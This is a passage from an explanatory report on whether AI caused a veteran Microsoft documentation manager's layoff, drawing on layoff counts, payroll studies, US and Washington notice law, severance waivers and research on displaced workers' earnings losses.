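Counts of layoffs seem more relevant to Williams's case than studies of hiring. The best-known monthly count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work. It adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. The *Challenger Report* for November 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2025) lists restructuring, closures and economic conditions as common reasons alongside AI, which employers first cited in 2023.

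US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 and gave AI as a reason for 20,992 of them, or 28%, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, about a fifth of the total, up from 54,694, or less than 5%, in the same months of 2025.

The count swings too much from month to month to be a good guide to what AI can do:

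- In December 2025 employers attributed only about 142 cuts to AI, judging by the difference between Challenger's running totals.
- In March 2026 the number was 15,341, a quarter of all cuts, as Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026) reports.
- In October it was 1,265, about 3% of the total.
- In November it was nearly 17 times as high as in October.

A few large announcements can dominate the monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI, so a 17-fold rise in one month does not mean that AI became 17 times better at office work. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced in November that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by the end of the decade, partly because of AI. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts for consumer products companies that month and 15,790 for Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters. One company's plan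 for the next four years may therefore account for much of November's AI total.

The firm's November totals for AI and for economic conditions add up without overlap, so it apparently assigns each cut to one reason. If an employer mentions AI alongside weak sales and a reorganisation, the firm could count all of the cuts under AI, or none of them.

MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) attributes about 50,000 of the layoffs in October 2025 to AI. Challenger counted only 48,414 layoffs attributed to AI in the first ten months of that year, so the article seems to have mistaken a running total for a single month's figure. It rightly adds that it was too soon to tell how far AI was to blame, whatever companies announced.

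Employers have reasons to overstate AI's role in layoffs, which critics call "AI washing". Investors are likely to prefer a company that is automating its work to one that hired too many people or can't sell its products. Some industries did overhire. In Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025), Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that some were correcting after the pandemic boom. Technology companies also sell AI, so blaming it for layoffs can advertise their products. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial report, names Block, Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that cited AI in large layoffs this year.

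Companies also have reasons to understate AI's role in layoffs. Staff who believe they will lose their jobs to AI may stop sharing what they know or look for work elsewhere, and customers may object. AI can also contribute indirectly. For example, a company may merge two teams because AI has reduced their work, and honestly call this a restructuring.

A count of layoffs based on employers' stated reasons depends heavily on wording. Coleman wrote that AI was not replacing the roles Microsoft cut in July, so such a count would presumably list them under another reason. If she had emphasised her next point, that AI can now automate some tasks, all 4,800 might have counted as AI cuts. The count probably omits Williams's layoff, because Microsoft made no known announcement in September and gave no public reason for the layoff.

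Employers announced 41% fewer job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier, even though AI-related cuts rose. More than half of the fall came from government, after the mass federal layoffs of 2025, so it is weak evidence that AI is harmless. AI's share of announced cuts rose partly because the total shrank.

Official figures don't suggest mass unemployment either. The economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to the Associated Press's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Employers have attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI since 2023. Even if AI caused all of them, they would equal only about a seventh of the white-collar jobs missing by the Burning Glass report's count.

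### Long-serving staff

If AI were putting large numbers of experienced workers out of work, their employment should have fallen behind in exposed occupations, and the Stanford study finds no such gap. This makes the headline about Williams less likely to be true. Attributing an experienced manager's layoff to AI requires more specific evidence than attributing a graduate's failure to find a first job in the same field to it.

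The argument has limits, because a national average can hide job losses in a single occupation. If 1,000 experienced documentation specialists lost their jobs to AI, and the study's group of experienced workers represented two million people, employment in the group would fall by 0.05%, which no payroll study could tell apart from noise. Williams also wasn't a typical experienced worker. Her field is among the most exposed, her employer was pressing staff to use AI, and she was teaching engineers to do part of her department's work.

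The payroll study also groups people by age, not by how long they have worked for their employer, so someone who joined a company last year can count as an experienced worker alongside someone who has been there for decades. Long-serving staff might be safer than recent recruits because they know things nobody has written down, or less safe because they often cost more. The published results can't show which is true.

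The finding that separations have not driven the change does not rule out more layoffs, because separations include resignations as well as dismissals. When new jobs are scarce, fewer people resign, so layoffs could rise while total separations stay the same.

Poleg suggests another reason long-serving staff might be affected late. A company may take months or years to notice that it can manage without someone, and he calls such a worker "unfired". The job then disappears at the next shock, when managers look for savings. On this account, AI would first reduce hiring, and experienced people would lose their jobs later, in rounds of cuts that the company attributes to costs.

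This explanation is appealing for a case like Williams's because it allows both AI and cost control to be causes of the same layoff. But it is hard to refute, because it fits stable employment among experienced workers as well as it fits falling employment. To test it, economists could check whether companies cut more deeply in exposed occupations when they next need to save money, and compare companies that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late.

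### Technical writers

None of the studies gives a separate employment figure for technical writers, and a reliable one would be hard to produce. The monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate covers about 60,000 homes, or roughly one in 2,200. If the United States has 50,000 technical writers, the survey would include only about two dozen of them, and the estimate would fall by more than a tenth if three moved to other occupations.

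ADP's records are more promising. They cover one worker in six, so they should include about 8,000 technical writers, enough to follow the occupation as a whole. But only a few hundred of those might be aged 22 to 25, which would make the comparison by age unreliable.

Job titles also make the data harder to interpret. Williams was a Principal Knowledge Engineering Manager and West was a Senior Content Developer. Neither title contains the word "writer", so someone who counted vacancies for technical writers would miss both posts. If companies increasingly use such titles, vacancies for "technical writers" could fall while documentation work stayed the same. A statistician might well classify Williams as a manager, in which case her layoff would not be counted among those of technical writers.

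The opposite error is also possible. When engineers take over the drafting, the statistics still count them as software engineers. Employment of technical writers would then fall even though people were still writing the documentation. To measure this transfer of tasks, researchers would need to know both how many writers have jobs and how engineers spend their hours, and payroll records don't show the latter.

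## Notice, severance and the cost of losing a long-held job

Employment law can allow a 24-year job to end the day after notice. If Williams worked in the United States, Microsoft may have had no duty to give her any notice. In some other countries she would still be on the payroll. Her place of work and the terms of her departure are not public, so we can say only which rules could have applied to her.

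### Notice in the United States

Nearly all American employment is "at will", meaning either side can end it at any time without notice or a stated reason. Employers may not dismiss someone for reasons such as race, sex, religion, disability or being 40 or older, and a contract can promise better terms. But long service alone does not create a right to notice. According to Nolo's *Washington Layoff Laws* (2024), employers in Microsoft's home state are free to lay workers off, although a union contract may give members first refusal of new vacancies or let them take a less senior colleague's job.

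The main exception is for large layoffs. Under the federal *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (WARN Act), an employer must give 60 days' written notice before it closes a site or carries out a mass layoff. Washington State has since added a stricter law. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 13 May 2025, according to Clark, Kaldor and colleagues' *Washington Enacts Mini-WARN Act Requiring Notice Before Certain Layoffs and Closures*. By coincidence, Microsoft began laying off about 6,000 people that day. The state law took effect on 27 July 2025, and the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 5525* (2025) summarises its terms.

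| | Federal WARN Act | Washington State law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employers covered | 100 or more full-time employees | 50 or more full-time employees in the state |
| What counts as a mass layoff | Within 30 days at one site, 500 job losses, or 50 if they are at least 33% of the staff there | 50 job losses within 30 days |
| Notice | 60 days, in writing | 60 days, in writing |
| Most an employer can owe each worker for giving no notice | 60 days' back pay and benefits | 60 days' back pay and benefits |

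The two laws differ most at big workplaces. Suppose a company cuts 400 jobs in a month on a campus of 10,000 people. That is fewer than 500 jobs and only 4% of the staff, so the federal law doesn't require notice, but Washington's does. Neither law requires notice if the company lays off one manager, or 40. (The federal act encourages employers to give notice of smaller cuts too, but sets no penalty for those that don't.)

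Under the federal law, groups of layoffs at one site that each fall below the threshold count as a single layoff if together they exceed it within 90 days, unless the employer shows that the causes were separate. Microsoft announced its July 2026 layoffs 78 days before Williams got her notice, so the two cuts could count together if both affected her site, depending on how many people lost their jobs there and when those jobs ended.

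Washington's threshold is also unclear for a company with several offices in the state. The statute's definition of a mass layoff, which Counsel Stack reproduces, does not mention a site, although its definition of a business closing does. Yet the Washington Employment Security Department, which receives the notices, writes in *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies* that the 50 job losses must be at a single site. Laying off 25 people in each of two cities would therefore require notice if losses at different sites count together, but not under the department's reading. The department acknowledges that only a court can decide whether an employer broke the law.

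The agency posts the notices it receives in a public database, after removing employees' details. A notice from Microsoft covering late September would be good evidence of a larger cut at the time Williams left. If there is no notice, the cut may have been small, or the job may have been outside Washington. A notice would probably not show whether AI was involved. Employers have to state whether they are moving the work elsewhere or contracting it out, but the bill report doesn't list automation among the required contents.

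### The last day of work and the last day of pay

An employer that owes 60 days' notice can still have the employee stop work immediately. It can keep the person on the payroll until the 60 days are over, or end the job at once and pay the wages for that period, because both laws subtract those wages from what the employer owes for not giving notice. Severance that requires people to sign away legal claims presumably doesn't reduce that amount, since the laws subtract voluntary payments only if they are unconditional.

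Microsoft laid off Joe Friend, a director of product management, in May 2025, but his paychecks continued until mid-July, according to NDTV's *Feels Like A Betrayal* (2025). The timing fits the federal notice period, since 60 days from the start of that round of layoffs was 12 July, but Microsoft may have had another reason for paying him until then.

According to the Hungarian account, Williams's employment ended on 23 September, but that could have been her last day of work rather than her last day on the payroll. If Microsoft kept paying her for 60 days after it told her, her pay would have run until 21 November, three days before the first press reports. If the cut was small and she worked in the United States, Microsoft may have owed her neither notice nor pay in place of it. The one-day gap between notice and departure is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft treated her differently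 from other staff it laid off.

Danish law gave Freddy Kristiansen, a principal product manager in Denmark, much more time. He joined Microsoft in 2002, when it bought his employer, Navision, and Microsoft laid him off in May 2025 after 23 years. Storyboard18's *Microsoft veteran returns to office after layoff* (2025) reports that anyone with more than nine years' service had a right to six months' notice, so he remained an employee until the end of November and was then to receive three months' severance.

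Microsoft had relieved Kristiansen of his duties, but he kept his laptop and access card and still visited the office to help colleagues. With the same notice period, Williams would have stayed on the payroll until March 2027. Danish law gave Kristiansen half a year to look for other work while still on salary, but his case doesn't show that it made his job safer, since he lost it in the same round as his American colleagues.

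### Signing away the right to sue

US law generally leaves severance to the employer. Many employers pay it in exchange for a waiver, in which the departing employee gives up the right to sue over the job or its ending. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, explains the rules for these waivers in *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*. The employer has to offer something the employee is not already due, so earned wages and holiday pay don't count.

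The rules are stricter for employees aged 40 or over, because Congress wanted anyone giving up an age discrimination claim to understand the agreement. The waiver must be in plain language, name the federal age discrimination law, and advise the employee in writing to consult a lawyer. It can't cover claims that arise after it is signed. The employee gets at least 21 days to consider the offer and seven days after signing to withdraw. Being 40 or over doesn't entitle an employee to more severance than a younger colleague.

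If the employer makes such an offer to a group, the time for considering it rises to 45 days. Two people are enough to make a group, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). The employer must also disclose:

- which part of the organisation it considered when it chose people
- any eligibility factors and time limits
- the job titles and ages of those it selected
- the ages of those in the same jobs or unit whom it did not select.

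This disclosure is meant to help workers judge whether the employer chose older people to lay off and kept younger ones. A list for Williams's department would also show whether Microsoft kept its documentation writers when it cut her job. It would not explain why Microsoft wanted fewer people in any given role.

Such a list may not exist, because Microsoft might have laid Williams off alone, under another country's law, or without asking for this kind of waiver. If Microsoft did issue a list, everyone in the unit whom it asked to sign a waiver should have received a copy.

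Waivers also give employers a reason to be careful about how they explain a dismissal. In one case the EEOC describes, a company told an employee it was dismissing him because of a reorganisation, and he signed a waiver. The company then hired a younger person for the job. When the dismissed employee sued, the company changed its explanation to poor performance, and the court held that fraud could invalidate the waiver. An employer that gives a specific reason may have to defend it later, which is one ordinary explanation for Microsoft's vagueness about individual layoffs.

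### Four people from the May 2025 layoffs

The layoffs that began on 13 May 2025 were Microsoft's largest since it cut 10,000 jobs in early 2023. *Microsoft began its largest mass layoff in years* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that they affected nearly 3% of the workforce, or about 6,000 people, at all levels and in many countries, with a focus on managers. Some outlets gave a figure of 6,800, probably calculated as 3% of Microsoft's 228,000 employees.

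Friend led a team of nine. Microsoft laid off 15 members of his working group, including him and four other managers. If every manager led nine people, managers would be about a tenth of the staff, but they were a third of those laid off in this group. One small group can't establish a pattern, though the high share of managers is consistent with what the company had said it would do. It also makes the removal of management layers a more credible explanation for Williams's layoff 16 months later, if she led a team.

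Mike Kostersitz, a product manager who lived in Washington State and worked on Azure, learned in a group call that he was being laid off after 31 years. His manager and two people who reported to him lost their jobs in the same round. In Business Today's *No one even told me personally* (2025), he says he would have expected a manager or vice president to tell him and explain why.

Microsoft also laid off people who worked on AI, including Gabriela de Queiroz, its director of AI for start-ups, who had joined in 2022. Storyboard18's *Microsoft lays off 6,000 in AI restructuring drive; director speaks out* (2025) quotes her as writing that staff were "asked to stop work immediately", though she chose to stay a little longer to attend meetings and say goodbye. Her case is only loosely parallel to Williams's, because she promoted AI among young companies rather than teaching colleagues to use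 it.

The best-known and least certain story from this round appears in Republic World's *Microsoft Layoff Hits 25-Year Veteran Selected by Algorithm* (2025). It is based on a social media post by an employee's wife, who wrote that her husband had been "randomly selected by a computer algorithm". The article cites no document, colleague or company statement to support the claim, which remains unproven.

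Random selection would be odd in a round of layoffs aimed at managers. Perhaps someone told the husband that the decision had nothing to do with his performance, or software listed people who met criteria set by managers. His wife said he was over 40, so if Microsoft laid him off as part of a group and asked for a waiver, he should have received the disclosure about job titles and ages. That disclosure would be a good place to start checking, because if the selection was random, the job titles of those laid off should roughly match the mix in the whole unit.

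### How economists measure the cost

Losing a long-held job can reduce someone's pay for years after they find another. Economists call people who lose a job in a closure or layoff "displaced workers". The US government officially defines long-tenured displaced workers as those aged 20 or over who had held the job for at least three years. The definition includes people whose employer abolished their position, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026).

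The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that about 3.3 million people lost long-held jobs from 2023 to 2025, 746,000 more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. In January 2026, 66.1% of them had work again. Not everyone else was looking for a job, since 17.0% of the men and 14.3% of the women had left the labour force. The survey mixes people who lost a job three years earlier with people who lost one the month before, so it doesn't show how long the search usually takes. It also doesn't track the same people's pay over many years.

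The founding study of long-term pay after displacement is by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*. They found that experienced workers who left shrinking firms suffered lasting losses of 25% a year on average. They explain the method in a companion article, *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (1993):

1. They took employers' records of quarterly earnings for 5% of Pennsylvania's workers, from 1974 to 1986.
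2. They picked out people with at least six years' service by the start of 1980 who then left a firm that had shrunk by 30% or more.
3. They compared these people with similarly long-serving workers who stayed with one employer throughout.
4. They measured how much the pay gap between the two groups had grown since well before the job losses.

The table shows average annual pay for people who lost their jobs in the last quarter of 1981, in 1987 dollars.

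| | 1974–79 | 1986 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displaced workers | $21,868 | $19,759 | −$2,108 |
| Workers who kept their jobs | $24,672 | $27,767 | +$3,095 |
| Gap | $2,804 | $8,008 | +$5,203 |

The displaced workers lost an estimated $5,203 a year, about 24% of what they used to earn. Their annual pay fell by $2,108, while the other workers' pay rose by $3,095. The estimate adds the two figures because the displaced workers could have expected a similar rise without the layoffs.

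The method assumes that the two groups' pay would otherwise have moved in parallel. That is plausible because the gap had been fairly steady for years. It began to widen about three years before people lost their jobs, as their firms ran into trouble, so the economists used a much earlier starting point.

Most of the loss came from lower earnings in later jobs. Even if unemployment caused all of the losses in the first 18 months, it would account for only about a quarter of the cumulative loss up to retirement. The estimate leaves out about a quarter of the long-serving workers who left these firms, because they never appeared in the state's earnings records again. Some had moved away or become self-employed, and others probably never found work. Counting them all as earning nothing would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points.

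### Newer estimates

Washington State's records are more useful for thinking about Microsoft, because employers there also report hours. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) applied the same method to people who lost long-held jobs in the state between 2008 and 2010. Their earnings were 48% lower in the quarter after the job loss and still 16% lower five years later.

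At first, about 80% of the earnings loss came from working fewer hours, mostly because people had no job. After five years, most people had found full-time work again, and 55% of the loss came from lower hourly pay.

Losing an employer that paid everyone well explained only 11% of the average long-term loss. Lachowska and colleagues conclude that most of the loss came from skills that were worth more at the old employer, or from an unusually good fit between the person and the job. In another version of the paper, they report that 70% of displaced workers moved to employers whose general pay level was as high or higher, yet these workers' hourly pay still fell substantially. That seems relevant to someone who has documented one company's products for decades. Any software company can use her ability to explain software, but knowing which engineer to ask about a particular setting is useful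 mainly at Microsoft.

More recent work suggests that outcomes vary widely around the average. Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, found no average loss among people who spent little or no time out of work, and large, lasting losses among those who were out of work for a long time. Finding a job quickly may itself protect earnings, but the people who do so may also be the ones employers most want. If speed itself matters, Kristiansen's six months' notice could be worth more than the same pay as a lump sum, because he could look for a job while still employed.

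In *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) found that losses vary widely even among people of the same age, sex and education who lost jobs at the same firm. Those who lost little had quickly changed industry, occupation or, especially, region. Others eventually made about as many changes, but more slowly, and some of them suffered catastrophic losses. Summarizing earlier research, Hanushek and colleagues put the usual long-term loss at 15–25%, but argue that this minority heavily influences the average. A typical displaced worker may therefore lose less than the average.

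### From factory closures to software staff

A person laid off by Microsoft in 2025 or 2026 would probably not count as displaced in either the Pennsylvania or the Washington study. Both counted only workers whose employer had shrunk by at least 30%, and Microsoft's cuts were about a tenth of that. The economists set this condition to exclude people who had resigned or been singled out by their employer. Their results therefore describe firms in serious trouble, while Microsoft's revenue was growing.

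The condition doesn't perfectly separate layoffs from resignations. Canadian employers record the reason for each departure, and *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement* (Birinci, Park and See, 2025) found that people there who were laid off around the time of a mass layoff had larger and longer-lasting losses than those who quit. Studies that can't tell the two groups apart may therefore understate the losses from a layoff.

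The workers were also different. Three quarters of the displaced workers in Pennsylvania came from manufacturing. In Washington, 41% came from a broad group of industries closer to software, including information, finance and professional services. But their average pay before the layoff was only about $50,000 a year in 2010 dollars, and the main sample included only people aged 20 to 50 who had claimed unemployment benefits at least once. Few senior managers at technology companies would fit that description.

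The Pennsylvania results for particular groups give mixed guidance on well-paid office staff:

| Group | Loss in the fifth year, as a share of 1979 earnings |
| --- | --- |
| All displaced workers | 26.9% |
| Primary metals, such as steel | 40.0% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 3.5% |
| Professional, business and entertainment services | 14.3% |
| Firms with more than 5,000 employees | 35.5% |

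A software specialist looks fairly safe judged by industry but badly exposed judged by employer size. The figures for the two office-based groups are based on only about 200 people each. Many of the largest firms were presumably steelmakers and other manufacturers, so part of the 35.5% may reflect the decline of steel more than firm size.

The Washington study is better evidence of what happens after someone leaves a high-paying employer. People who had worked for the top fifth of employers by pay premium lost about 12% in the long run, compared with about 18% for everyone else. More than half of that 12% came from losing the employer's premium. A former Microsoft employee could keep all her skills and still earn less because few other companies pay as well.

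The research is divided on whether education reduces the harm from losing a job. Hanushek and colleagues write that earlier studies found that older and less-educated workers were worst affected. The Chicago Fed describes displacement as particularly costly for people with a bachelor's degree, although they are less likely to lose their jobs.

Severance may cover less of the loss than it seems to. In an invented but plausible example, someone earning $200,000 a year would get about $77,000 from 20 weeks' severance pay. If their pay then stayed 16% below what it would have been, they would lose $32,000 a year. The severance would cover less than two and a half years of that loss, even if they started a new job immediately.

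Shares can matter as much as salary at a technology company, and two people with decades at Microsoft left in the same round of layoffs on quite different terms. Kostersitz qualified for a policy that lets people aged 55 or over with at least 15 consecutive years' service keep receiving shares after they leave. Friend had worked at the company for more than 20 years in total, but in three separate spells, the last of which began in 2018. He had planned to stay until at least 65, when he could have left and kept receiving most of his shares, but he was laid off three years too early.

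How much documentation specialists lose probably depends most on whether other companies still want their skills. In Pennsylvania, people who lost jobs outside manufacturing and found work in the same narrow industry earned 20.5% less in the fifth year after the job loss, while those who moved into manufacturing earned 31.4% less. The local economy mattered too. The estimated loss was 33.9% for people who lost jobs in Pittsburgh in 1982, during the collapse of steel, and 19.1% for those who lost jobs in Philadelphia in 1985.

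If Microsoft cut a documentation manager to remove a layer of management, she could look for similar work at another software company. If AI is letting engineers everywhere write their own documentation, many of those companies will be cutting the same jobs, and her position will be more like a Pittsburgh steelworker's. Kostersitz's search is slight evidence that experience alone may not be enough. Six months after his layoff, he had interviewed at several companies but had no job, and a career adviser Microsoft provided had suggested removing his early roles from his résumé. To measure the effect on documentation staff properly, researchers would need to follow the pay of those laid off in 2025 and 2026 for at least five years, so comparable results can't arrive before the early 2030s.
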